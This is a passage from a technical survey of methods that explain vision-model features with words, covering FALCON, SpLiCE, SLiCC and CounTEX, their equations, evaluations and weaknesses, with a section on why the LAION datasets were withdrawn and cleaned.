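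Deleting a word completely can also be too drastic. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) call this step brittle in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, because a concept may be partly relevant. Their method subtracts what the images share before it chooses a name. It pairs each activating image with the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the neuron less than average. If $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the embeddings of the two images, scaled to length 1, the adjusted embedding is

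$$v=u^+-\gamma\,(u^+\cdot u^-)\,u^-$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the subtraction, from 0 to 1. The method sums these vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and picks the word whose CLIP embedding fits the result best.

One feature was active for spider webs, but nearly all of its top images also contained spiders. Other methods named it "spider" or "garden spider". FALCON compared these images with contrast images that had spiders and insects but no webs, and named the feature "spider web". For an elephant feature, the contrast images showed other animals in similar landscapes. Full subtraction removed so much of what animals have in common that the name became "elephant tree", a plant. With partial subtraction ($\gamma=0.5$), the name was "African elephant".

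Bouanani and colleagues also tested names by generating pictures from them. For 200 neurons in a ResNet-50, the pictures based on their method's names produced on average 34.4% of a neuron's maximum activation, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for SemanticLens, the method they had extended. On skin lesion images, their method did worse than SemanticLens, with a correlation between names and activations of 0.12 compared with 0.18. The activating and contrast images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction removed much of the useful information too. Subtracting less helps, but the method still depends on what the probe dataset contains, and Bouanani and colleagues warn that specialised datasets may have no good contrast images.

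### Features that are hard to explain alone

According to their abstract, Kalibhat and colleagues could explain fewer than 20% of features individually. To qualify, a feature had to exceed a strict threshold, 16 standard deviations above the average feature value, on more than ten images. Among the six self-supervised networks in their appendix, between 6.0% and 25.6% of features passed, with two networks above 20%. In a ResNet-50 trained as an ordinary classifier, 0.68% passed, or about 14 of 2,048 features. Even these shares overstate how many features FALCON can explain, because some features that pass respond to very different things, such as one in a DINO network that was active for both mushrooms and water towers.

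Features are often easier to interpret in pairs than alone. Feature 763 of the same network responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and feature 1927 responds to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activate both show morels, while those that activate both 763 and feature 1007 show coral reefs.

FALCON finds such groups automatically by listing the features that are above the threshold for each image and grouping images with the same list. It keeps a group if the group contains more than ten images and their average CLIP similarity is high enough. Most groups have one or two features, and some have as many as nine. The ordinary classifier had 91 interpretable groups, while the five self-supervised networks in the same comparison had between 182 and 293 each.

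FALCON selects groups whose images CLIP already scores as similar, so these counts are not independent evidence that groups are easier to understand. Requiring two features to be active also narrows the set of images, which should make the set easier to describe. A description of the pair covers only the images where both are active, so knowing that features 763 and 1927 together indicate morels doesn't explain what 763 contributes to a decision about a coral reef.

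Feature names can help explain a classifier's decisions. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to get a class's score, so the largest products show which features contributed most. Kalibhat and colleagues describe a goose that a SimCLR-based classifier labelled "wing". They suggest that the bird's aircraft-like shape and the sky behind it misled the network. The products are exact, but the explanation also depends on how accurate the features' names are, and it can't include unnamed features.

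### Passing the words to another network

Kalibhat and colleagues also tried to reuse the words for a second network without running FALCON again. They passed the same images through both networks and learned a matrix $Z$ that turns the second network's features into the first's:

$$\min_Z\;\lVert Z^{\top}H_{\text{second}}-H_{\text{first}}\rVert^2$$

The columns of each $H$ are the vectors for the images. A large weight in $Z$ links a feature in the second network to one in the first, and the second network's feature is then given the same words as the first's. The paper used this to transfer words from SimCLR to MoCo, another self-supervised network. In the seven examples shown, the top images for the linked MoCo features matched the words.

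The Komondor feature is linked to MoCo's features 139 and 417. But 139 is also one of the two features linked to "pineapple", "fruit" and "tropical", so neither set of words alone describes 139. The matrix can reconstruct a SimCLR feature from a combination of MoCo features, which is weaker than finding a MoCo feature with the same meaning. Both networks learned from ImageNet without labels, so the examples don't show whether words would transfer to a network trained on different images.

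### Whether the captions describe the feature or the crop

CLIP compares captions with a crop and has no information about the feature, so the crop is the only connection between the captions and the feature. If Grad-CAM marks a dog's head, the captions will be about heads, ears and breeds, even if the feature responds to the texture of the fur. LAION's captions also contain names and sales language that describe neither the feature nor the crop. Every participant in the human study rejected words such as "Netherlands" and "worth".

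In that study, three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the six highest-ranked words for each of 93 features. They saw the cropped activating images and the contrast images, and said which words fitted only the activating ones. A word counted as relevant unless at least two of the three rejected it. Kalibhat and colleagues report a precision of 0.86 for the top five words, meaning that 86% were relevant, and a recall of 0.84.

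Precision is good, and the ranking is useful, since precision falls from 95% for the top word alone to 84% for all six. Recall is less impressive than it looks, because it is the share of relevant words that appear in the top five, and only the six words on the list could count as relevant. If the relevant words were spread evenly over the six places, the top five would contain 83% of them. The figure therefore gives almost no information about concepts that FALCON missed.

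In a separate comparison covering 115 features, participants preferred FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's descriptions 13.5% and Network Dissection's labels 0.1%. They were asked to choose the description that fitted the activating images but not the contrast images, which favours FALCON because it was designed to make that distinction. The comparison didn't include CLIP-Dissect.

Both studies showed participants contrast images, which makes them better tests than ratings based only on highly activating images, but FALCON had already used the same contrast images to remove words. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) instead tests names on new images, which an image generator makes from each name. A name's score is how often one of these images activates the neuron more than an ordinary ImageNet picture does, so guessing gives 0.5. For output neurons, whose correct names are known,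 the true name scored 0.98 or more and a random one scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

FALCON's names for hidden neurons in a ResNet-18 scored about 0.5, no better than chance, while CLIP-Dissect did much better. However, FALCON's original settings left fewer than 50 neurons to explain, so Kopf and colleagues switched off its selection thresholds to compare the methods on randomly chosen neurons. Most of the tested neurons were therefore ones that FALCON would normally leave unnamed. The result shows that FALCON's captions are unreliable without those thresholds, but it is weak evidence about the Komondor feature and others like it.

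### The withdrawal of the LAION datasets

The version of LAION-400M that FALCON used is no longer available. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B, which contains links to images rather than the images themselves, linked to many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material. The researchers did most of the work by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material. They did not view the abuse images, and they reported the web addresses to child-protection organisations, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

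LAION (2023), the non-profit that released the datasets, announced on 19 December that it was temporarily taking them down. The announcement covered its datasets in general, so researchers who used LAION-400M also lost their source.

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of LAION-5B called Re-LAION-5B. LAION had checked the dataset against lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford, and removed 2,236 matching links, including 1,008 that Stanford had reported. LAION considers 2,236 an upper limit on the links to known abuse material, since many were probably already dead.

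Automatic filters removed far more. One version of the new dataset leaves out about 65 million of the original pairs, and a stricter one leaves out 176 million, including most sexually explicit images. Because many of the deleted pairs were harmless, people with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

LAION says that removing so small a share has no significant effect on the size of the dataset. That is true, but it doesn't show whether an explanation built from the captions would stay the same. LAION applies the stricter filter to its derived datasets. If it removed about 3% of LAION-400M, as it did of LAION-5B, and the losses were spread evenly, the chance that all five captions for a crop survived would be

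$$0.97^5\approx0.86$$

About one crop in seven would then get at least one new caption. This would probably change little for the Komondor feature, because the next-closest caption is likely to contain similar words. But the losses are uneven, and features that respond to skin, underwear or swimwear could lose many more of their captions, so their words might change.

Repeating the original FALCON experiment exactly would require the old captions, but LAION urges everyone who still has the old LAION-5B to move to the new version. Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, has disabled a copy of the original and refers users to the cleaned version in its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*. Researchers can still use image-text models trained on the old data, but they can't retrain them on the same pairs without keeping data that LAION has asked them to replace.

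As of 2026, LAION still lists Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, among its resources. The cleaned successor to LAION-400M is available on Hugging Face to anyone who logs in and agrees to share contact information, though LAION has not added a description of its contents. An earlier copy of Schuhmann's page linked to downloads of CLIP embeddings and a search index, but the current one has no download section. Kalibhat and colleagues say that ready-made text embeddings saved them time, and someone repeating their work may now have to compute hundreds of millions of embeddings.

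FALCON uses only LAION's text, so dead image links don't affect it. Each feature's explanation depends on only a few captions, so researchers could publish the retrieved captions and their similarities along with the final words. Others could then recalculate every Word Score without the dataset, but they couldn't check whether CLIP had retrieved the right captions.

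## SpLiCE: rewriting an image embedding as caption words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, present SpLiCE as a way to read CLIP's embeddings without training anything or labelling any images. It uses a fixed list of words from LAION's captions to explain one image at a time, whereas FALCON retrieves whole captions for a feature and then ranks the words in them. The user can supply any image. SpLiCE takes the image's CLIP embedding, which is 512 numbers in the version most of the experiments use, and looks for a few words whose own CLIP embeddings add up to roughly the same vector. For ImageNet's pictures of digital clocks, the words include "lcd display" and "countdown".

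### The vocabulary

Bhalla and colleagues counted the one- and two-word phrases in LAION-400M's captions, leaving out unsafe text. (They name LAION-5B instead in their discussion of limitations.) They removed near-duplicates until no two embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped two-word phrases whose embedding was that close to the average of the two words' embeddings, since such a phrase adds little. From the rest they kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "birthday party".

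SpLiCE uses a list of caption words rather than one written by experts or a language model because the caption list isn't tied to a task and involves few outside assumptions about which concepts matter. The captions also resemble the text CLIP learned from, so the list may reveal associations and mistakes in CLIP that a curator wouldn't think to look for.

But some entries, such as "blackandwhite bw" and "last post", are hard to use in an explanation. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, took the 10,000 most frequent words from the same captions and found misspellings among them. They also suspect that the list has too few words for satellite images.

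### When an embedding is a sum of words

Bhalla and colleagues describe an image by a list of amounts $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_k$, one for each concept, and put everything else, such as lighting and camera angle, into a separate noise term. An embedding is then a short sum of word vectors if four conditions hold:

1. Each image contains only a few of the possible concepts, so most of the $\omega_i$ are zero.
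2. CLIP's embedding depends on the concepts and not on the noise.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so doubling the amount of a concept doubles its contribution, and the contributions add up.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $c_i$ is the embedding of a text that contains only concept $i$, the conditions give

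$$f(x)=\sum_i \omega_i\,c_i$$

with few non-zero terms. The proof in the appendix uses a fifth condition, that each $c_i$ is simply the embedding of a word. This assumes that every concept CLIP has learned has a word in the list, which is the assumption most likely to fail for a vocabulary built from captions. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. They use them to work out when a decomposition of this kind makes sense.

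The SpLiCE paper tested the third condition by placing one picture in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, then finding the weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings that came closest to the canvas's embedding. With ImageNet pictures, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the canvas's embedding. For pairs of COCO captions joined into one text, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47 and the cosine similarity was 0.88.

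A cosine of 0.76 means the sum accounts for about 58% of the squared length of the canvas's embedding. The sum for two unrelated pictures would account for about 14%, if the average cosine between any two pictures is around 0.3, as Bhalla and colleagues report for COCO. So embeddings add up to a considerable degree, but far from exactly. The test combines whole pictures side by side, so it doesn't show that "red" and "apple" add up in the same way when both describe one object.

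### The gap between image and text embeddings

The fourth condition fails for CLIP's raw embeddings. In COCO, the average cosine similarity is around 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. Image embeddings occupy one narrow cone of the space and text embeddings another, which researchers call the modality gap. A sum of word vectors with positive weights stays inside the text cone, so it can't come close to an image embedding.

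SpLiCE corrects for this by centring, which means subtracting an average from each group. For an image embedding $u$ and the embedding $t_j$ of word $j$, the centred versions are

$$z=\frac{u-\mu_{\text{img}}}{\|u-\mu_{\text{img}}\|},\qquad c_j=\frac{t_j-\mu_{\text{con}}}{\|t_j-\mu_{\text{con}}\|}$$

The image average $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is computed from COCO's training photographs, and the word average $\mu_{\text{con}}$ from the vocabulary. Subtracting each average from its own group of embeddings makes the average cosine similarity zero, both within each group and between the two.

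To check that centring doesn't remove useful content, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the image average. The resulting words were "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which mostly indicate that something is a photograph. But this average comes from COCO, which contains everyday scenes. With x-rays or satellite pictures, subtracting it would leave much of what the images have in common, and the same few words could turn up for every image. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), which applies SpLiCE to embeddings of geographic locations, uses an average for locations when it rebuilds an embedding.

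*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that subtracting the averages from the image and text embeddings helps when searching for images with text, but that the two groups still have different distributions even with equal averages.

### Choosing the words

Let $C$ be the matrix with the word vectors $c_j$ as its columns, and $w$ the list of weights. Ideally, SpLiCE would use as few words as possible while staying close to the image:

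$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|w\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(z,Cw)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $\|w\|_0$ is the number of words with a non-zero weight and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Solving this exactly could require trying an enormous number of word combinations. Bhalla and colleagues therefore solve a relaxed version, which penalises the sum of the weights instead of the number of words:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

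Standard software solves this quickly. The penalty $\lambda$ controls the length of the list, because a word gets a positive weight only if it matches the unexplained part of the embedding by at least $\lambda$. Values of 0.2 to 0.3 usually give 5 to 20 words, within the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended. SpLiCE turns the words back into an embedding by adding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ to $Cw$ and rescaling the result to length 1.

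The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of a concept usually has no clear meaning. "Tiger", for example, has no opposite. Even when a word does have an opposite, as "day" does, the two embeddings don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. A word and the same word with "not" in front had an average cosine of 0.61 even after centring. A negative weight on "day" would therefore not mean "night", so the vocabulary includes both words.

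When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the chosen words were further from those in people's captions for the same COCO images. Without negative weights, however, SpLiCE cannot represent that an image lacks something.

### Accuracy with a few words

Bhalla and colleagues measured how much information the words preserve by rebuilding each image's embedding from its words, then classifying the image by comparing the rebuilt embedding with the class names. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ImageNet in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* to compare SpLiCE with their own method, GRACE.

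| Dataset | Original CLIP embedding | Rebuilt from words | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 96% | 96% | Bhalla and colleagues |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% | Bhalla and colleagues |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% | Bhalla and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 42.9% | Peirone and colleagues |

The first four results use 20 to 35 words per image. The rewriting works well for broad classes but much worse for ImageNet's narrow ones. Bhalla and colleagues point out that one or two words can't easily describe a "red-breasted merganser" (a kind of duck) or an "American Staffordshire terrier", and that accuracy rose substantially when they added ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary.

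The SpLiCE paper also compares vocabularies. Caption words gave much higher accuracy than random vectors or a dictionary learned from COCO embeddings, with 15,000 entries in each. A list of concepts written by a language model did worse than caption words on CIFAR-100. In the same test, 10,000 words from COCO's captions worked almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION's, and cutting either list to 5,000 lowered accuracy. CIFAR-100 has everyday classes such as "woman" and "camel", so the result may not carry over to specialised images.

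In a user study, participants saw the six most important words for each of 20 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. They rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant to the picture and more informative than those of two earlier methods. These ratings show that the words suit the pictures, but participants couldn't tell whether CLIP's embedding contains anything else.

### The part that the words leave out

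The rebuilt embeddings work well for classification but are not very similar to the originals. Their cosine similarity with CLIP's embeddings is often no higher than that of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the second condition failing. They think CLIP's embeddings contain both the meaning of an image and noise such as lighting, and that the words capture only the meaning, which is all that classification needs.

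There is another explanation. Write the original embedding as the rebuilt one plus a remainder, $u=\hat u+r$. The score for a class whose name has the embedding $t$ is

$$u\cdot t=\hat u\cdot t+r\cdot t$$

High accuracy shows only that $r\cdot t$ seldom changes which class ranks first. The remainder could still contain meaningful details that are irrelevant to these class names, such as the number of objects or their positions. Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely mention such details, so the vocabulary is poorly suited to expressing them.

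The division between meaning and noise is also less clear than the four conditions suggest. Bhalla and colleagues count camera angle and lighting as noise, yet their own examples include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". These terms are in the vocabulary because photographers and sellers write them in captions. Whether a property counts as noise seems to depend partly on whether people mention it in captions.

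Finding a photograph's caption is a harder test than classifying it, because a caption describes a particular scene. Peirone and colleagues used each photograph's embedding to find its caption among many. With CLIP's original embeddings, the correct caption ranked first for 67.2% of photographs from Flickr30k, a set of captioned pictures, and for 51.9% of those from COCO. With SpLiCE's embeddings, the figures fell to 36.4% and 32.3%. On ImageNet, the two kinds of embedding gave the same predicted class only 51.3% of the time. Losses this large mean that the part of the embedding SpLiCE leaves out is not just noise.

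The caption searches suggest that the remainder includes a good deal of meaning, but they don't show how much of the loss comes from missing words and how much from keeping the list short. Another result from Bhalla and colleagues suggests that less is lost. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of CIFAR-100 and tested it on embeddings rebuilt from only three words, and accuracy fell by one point, from 97% to 96%. The caption searches are better evidence, though, because accuracy was still 97% with 117 words, so the classifier test may be too easy to reveal what is missing.

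### "Woman" and "swimwear" in CIFAR-100

SpLiCE can summarise a whole dataset by decomposing every image and averaging the weights. Bhalla and colleagues did this for the "man" and "woman" classes of CIFAR-100. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for women. For men, the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel".

They then looked at the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images in the "woman" class, about 12%, show women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. They don't give a matching count for men, so the comparison between the classes relies on SpLiCE's weights, but the pictures confirm that the words describe something real. Nobody had to suspect the problem in advance or label any clothing, and a vocabulary of concepts chosen to tell men from women might well have left out "swimwear".

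The images don't support every association SpLiCE finds. "Lilac flowers" ranked highly for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation images in that class have purple flowers. But "doll" was the seventh most common concept for kimonos, although all the pictures showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP, or the captions it learned from, associates people in kimonos with dolls. The list of words doesn't show whether an association comes from the dataset or from CLIP, so finding out requires looking at the images.

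### When the right word is missing

An invented example shows what happens when the vocabulary lacks a word. Suppose the word vectors for "spoon" and "soup" are at right angles, and the vector for "ladle" has a cosine of 0.6 with "spoon" and 0.4 with "soup". The embedding of a ladle photograph points in the same direction as the vector for "ladle". The embedding of a photograph of a spoon in a bowl of soup has a cosine of 0.8 with "spoon" and 0.6 with "soup". The penalty $\lambda$ is 0.2.

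If "ladle" is in the vocabulary, it alone describes the first photograph, with a weight of $1-0.2=0.8$. The remainder of the embedding has a dot product of only 0.12 with "spoon" and 0.08 with "soup". Both are below the penalty, so neither word appears. Without "ladle", the description uses both "spoon" and "soup". Their embeddings are at right angles, so each word's weight is its cosine with the photograph's embedding minus the penalty.

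| Photograph | Vocabulary with "ladle" | Vocabulary without "ladle" |
|---|---|---|
| Ladle | ladle 0.8 | spoon 0.4, soup 0.2 |
| Spoon in soup | spoon 0.6, soup 0.4 | spoon 0.6, soup 0.4 |

In the right-hand column, both photographs get the same two words in the same order. A reader would conclude that the first shows a spoon and some soup, though it contains neither. The weights do little to reveal this mistake, since a spoon in a cluttered kitchen could also have a weight of 0.4. The reconstruction is worse for the ladle, with a cosine of 0.72 compared with almost 1 for the spoon in soup. But a low cosine isn't a reliable sign that the words are wrong, because SpLiCE's reconstructions are mostly poor, even for images that its words describe well.

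Real decompositions show the same effect. SpLiCE described the class of curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues say that this describes the breed perfectly, as a black retriever with a poodle's coat. It does for someone who knows what is in the pictures, but someone who had only the words might think that the class contained poodles, or crosses between poodles and retrievers.

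A concept missing from the vocabulary may not show up as reconstruction error. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that if even the best combination of the vocabulary's vectors misses the true concepts by at least $\delta$, the reconstruction error is at least $\delta$ multiplied by a constant that depends on the data. But 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span all 512 dimensions of CLIP's space, so some combination of them matches any concept exactly. In that case $\delta$ is zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

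Requiring non-negative weights doesn't change this. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that such weights can reproduce a direction only if it lies in the vectors' cone, the set of all their non-negative combinations. In SpLiCE, that cone is the whole space. Subtracting the vocabulary's average makes the word vectors sum to zero before rescaling, so the negative of any one equals the sum of the others. Non-negative weights can therefore reproduce every direction that weights of either sign can, and by Carathéodory's theorem they never need more than 512 words to do it.

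Bhalla and colleagues report that SpLiCE fully recovers CLIP's accuracy on three datasets when it uses 512 words per image. This follows from the geometry of the embedding space, and almost any large vocabulary would do the same, even one without the right words. The vocabulary matters only when SpLiCE is limited to a few words per image. If the right word is missing then, the words nearest to it are used instead.

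Different short lists can also fit about equally well, because many words have similar embeddings. Kamiya and colleagues used SpLiCE to study prompts, the phrases that CLIP compares with images, before and after training adjusted them to improve accuracy. For the satellite class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" ranked highly before training, and "defend" and "baseman" afterwards. They warn that some of these changes may come from similar words replacing one another rather than from the training. The adjusted prompts needed about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98, and even that close a match doesn't show that the top ten words are right. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies a similar decomposition to CLIP's internal weights, adds that choosing words only to reduce the error can produce a set that makes little sense together.

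A user who suspects a word is missing from the list can add it and run SpLiCE again. If the weight moves from "spoon" and "soup" to "ladle", the old words were probably substitutes for it. A new list may be better for a specialised subject. *FLiP* (2026) builds a new list to apply SpLiCE to sentence embeddings, taking 6,500 single words and 3,500 two-word phrases from the transcripts in its own training data. Neither approach helps with a concept that nobody thought to add and that the source texts don't mention.

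### Learning concept directions from labelled images

Later methods do not rely on word vectors to rebuild an image. Zhao and colleagues find directions in the image embeddings first and look for descriptions of them afterwards. They report closer reconstructions than SpLiCE's with similar numbers of concepts. Li, Phan and colleagues instead learn the directions from images that people have labelled with broad concepts, such as "animal" (*Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, 2025).

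SLiCC represents each concept with a group of vectors, between 5 and 20 in the main version, instead of a single word vector. The non-negative combinations of a group form that concept's cone. During training, SLiCC rebuilds each image's embedding using only the groups for the concepts the image is labeled with. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, it would use the "animal" and "furniture" groups and adjust their vectors until the two parts add up to something close to the embedding. After training, SLiCC can extract the "animal" part of a new photograph's embedding and search for images that match it.

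Li and colleagues tested this on COCO with 12 broad concepts. In the easier test, when searching for the animal in a dog photograph, a result counted as correct if it showed any animal. In the harder test, it had to show a dog, although the training labels didn't distinguish dogs from other animals. The table gives the mean average precision of the top 20 results with the CLIP architecture from SpLiCE's main experiments.

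| What the search uses | Same broad concept | Same specific object |
|---|---|---|
| Whole CLIP embedding | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| SpLiCE words related to the concept | 68.3% | 53.8% |
| SLiCC, trained on human labels | 92.9% | 74.2% |
| SLiCC, trained on labels from CLIP | 88.7% | 67.3% |

SLiCC had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 20,000 labelled COCO images, while SpLiCE used none. SLiCC's result in the harder test is still informative. A cone can represent differences between animals that have no names in the training labels, so it doesn't have to represent a dog as a mixture of other words. SpLiCE's search did worse than the whole embedding in both tests, which is further evidence that its words leave out meaningful information.

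But SLiCC can name only the 12 concepts in its labels. It can find more dogs without being able to label them as dogs, and it could not have produced the word "swimwear" for CIFAR-100 unless someone had first labelled swimwear.

### Which classifiers SpLiCE can explain

SpLiCE can explain a classifier that works on CLIP embeddings. If a linear classifier multiplies the embedding by a vector $a$, its score for an embedding rebuilt from words is

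$$a\cdot\hat u=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(a\cdot c_j)+a\cdot\mu_{\text{img}}}{\|Cw+\mu_{\text{img}}\|}$$

Each term $w_j\,(a\cdot c_j)$ is the amount one word adds to or subtracts from the score, before dividing by the common length. These amounts are exact for the rebuilt embedding. If the classifier normally uses the original embedding, the explanation leaves out the remainder, which may also have influenced the decision.

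Users can also edit the words. Bhalla and colleagues trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water. It recognised only 48% of waterbirds shown on land. After they removed the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases containing "forest", it recognised 60% of them, and its accuracy on landbirds fell by only one percentage point. The classifier had therefore relied on the background, and the removed words described at least part of what it used.

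The same procedure can't explain a ResNet trained on scene photographs, because that network never uses CLIP's embedding. SpLiCE would list the concepts in CLIP's embedding of the picture, whether or not the ResNet responds to them. For the same reason, the swimwear finding describes CIFAR-100's images and doesn't show that a classifier trained on them relies on swimwear. SLiCC also works on DINOv2, a network trained without captions, but only for concepts that people have labelled. To use CLIP's words for another network, researchers first have to learn a mapping from that network's embeddings to CLIP's. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a linear mapping.

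## Connecting an ordinary classifier to a text vocabulary

A ResNet trained on ImageNet turns each photograph into a vector, but words have no position in its vector space because the network learned only from pictures and class numbers. To explain the network in words, researchers train a map between its space and one that contains text. FALCON used a similar map from SimCLR to MoCo, though both are image networks.

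CounTEX uses two maps, one into CLIP's space and one back. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to produce counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change in a picture for the classifier to choose a different class. An earlier method with the same aim, CCE, uses concept activation vectors, so its results depend on the pictures that someone collects for each concept. Kim and colleagues learned vectors for CCE's 170 concepts twice, from different random sets of 30 pictures. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, and the two sets of vectors ranked the concepts very differently when explaining the same predictions. CCE can also mix up concepts that often appear together in pictures, such as grass and green. When it explained why a classifier chose "Granny Smith"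 over "strawberry", it gave "grass" a large weight, although the photograph of the apple had no grass.

### Directions made from text

CounTEX needs no concept pictures. It takes a neutral prompt, "A photo of object", and a second prompt that adds the concept, such as "A photo of red object". If $T$ is CLIP's text network, the direction for concept $c$ is the difference between the two embeddings, scaled to length 1:

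$$v_c=\frac{T(\text{prompt with }c)-T(\text{neutral prompt})}{\|T(\text{prompt with }c)-T(\text{neutral prompt})\|}$$

The wording depends on the kind of concept. It is "A photo of object made of {}" for a material and "A photo of object containing {}" for a part. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels what they share, including the offset between CLIP's text and image embeddings, so it makes sense to add the result to an image embedding.

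The vocabulary for the general examples is Broden's 1,197 concept names. The words therefore come from a hand-labelled dataset, and captions contribute only through CLIP's training. Adding a concept only requires typing it.

### Two maps and a search

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's features for image $x$, $h$ the final layer that turns them into class scores, and $u(x)$ CLIP's embedding of the same image. The map $P$ goes from the classifier's space to CLIP's, and $Q$ goes back. Both are small networks, trained on ImageNet pictures without labels to minimise

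$$\|P(f(x))-u(x)\|^2,\qquad \|Q(u(x))-f(x)\|^2$$

A few further rounds of training also penalise the error of a round trip, $\|Q(P(f(x)))-f(x)\|^2$. The classifier itself doesn't change.

To explain a prediction, the user picks a target class. CounTEX then searches for weights $w_c$ that make the classifier choose the target when it receives the altered features

$$Q\Bigl(P(f(x))+\sum_c w_c\,v_c\Bigr)$$

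The search lowers the sum of the classification error for the target class and two penalties. One penalty favours few and small weights, and the other keeps the altered embedding close to the original. The search stops as soon as the predicted class changes. A positive weight means adding the concept, and a negative one means removing it.

In one example, a ResNet-18 trained on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of 50 animal classes, correctly labelled a photograph "lion", and the target was "leopard". The three highest weights were for "dotted", "polka-dotted" and "studded", and the three lowest were for "fur", "pleated" and "hair". Spots are the obvious difference between the two animals, and "hair" and "fur" may refer to a mane. But the top three concepts are near-synonyms, and it isn't clear what removing "pleated" from a lion would mean. SpLiCE forbids negative weights partly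 for this reason. In another example, changing a polar bear to a grizzly required more "brown" and less "white", which is sensible, but it also required more "monastery", which has no obvious connection to either animal.

### Testing the weights against animal attributes

AwA2 and CUB list which attributes each class has, and Kim and colleagues used these lists as a reference. If the prediction is "zebra" and the target is "polar bear", attributes that only polar bears have should get higher weights than those that only zebras have. The score is the probability that a random polar-bear-only attribute ranks above a random zebra-only attribute, so guessing gives 0.5.

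| Classifier | Dataset | CCE | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP | AwA2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Linear layer on CLIP | CUB | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18 | AwA2 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | CUB | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | AwA2 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | CUB | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX does better in every row, but the reference describes the animals, not the classifier. A method would score perfectly if it ignored the classifier and looked up facts about zebras, and a correct explanation would score poorly if the classifier relied on backgrounds. CLIP has learned from captions what many animals look like, so its knowledge alone could account for much of the result.

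CounTEX's explanations also hardly change when synonyms replace words in the prompts, such as "having" for "containing". Kim and colleagues contrast this with CCE, whose explanations change with the choice of pictures, but swapping in a synonym is a much smaller change than collecting new pictures.

### A bottleneck built from class names

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2026), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to using CLIP. They argue that mapping a classifier's features into CLIP's space in practice means interpreting CLIP, and that it can introduce CLIP's faults, such as being misled by writing in a picture. Their method, U-F²-CBM, turns a trained classifier into a concept bottleneck model using only the classifier's outputs, its class names and a text encoder that has never processed an image.

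The text encoder turns each class name, in the phrase "an image of a {class}", into a vector. A small network then learns to map the classifier's features into the encoder's space. If $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the mapped image and the name of class $i$, and $o_i$ is the probability that the original classifier gives that class, training minimises

$$-\sum_i o_i\log\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)}$$

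The loss is smallest when the similarities reproduce the classifier's probabilities, including those for its second- and third-ranked classes. Minimizing the loss requires images but no labels or captions.

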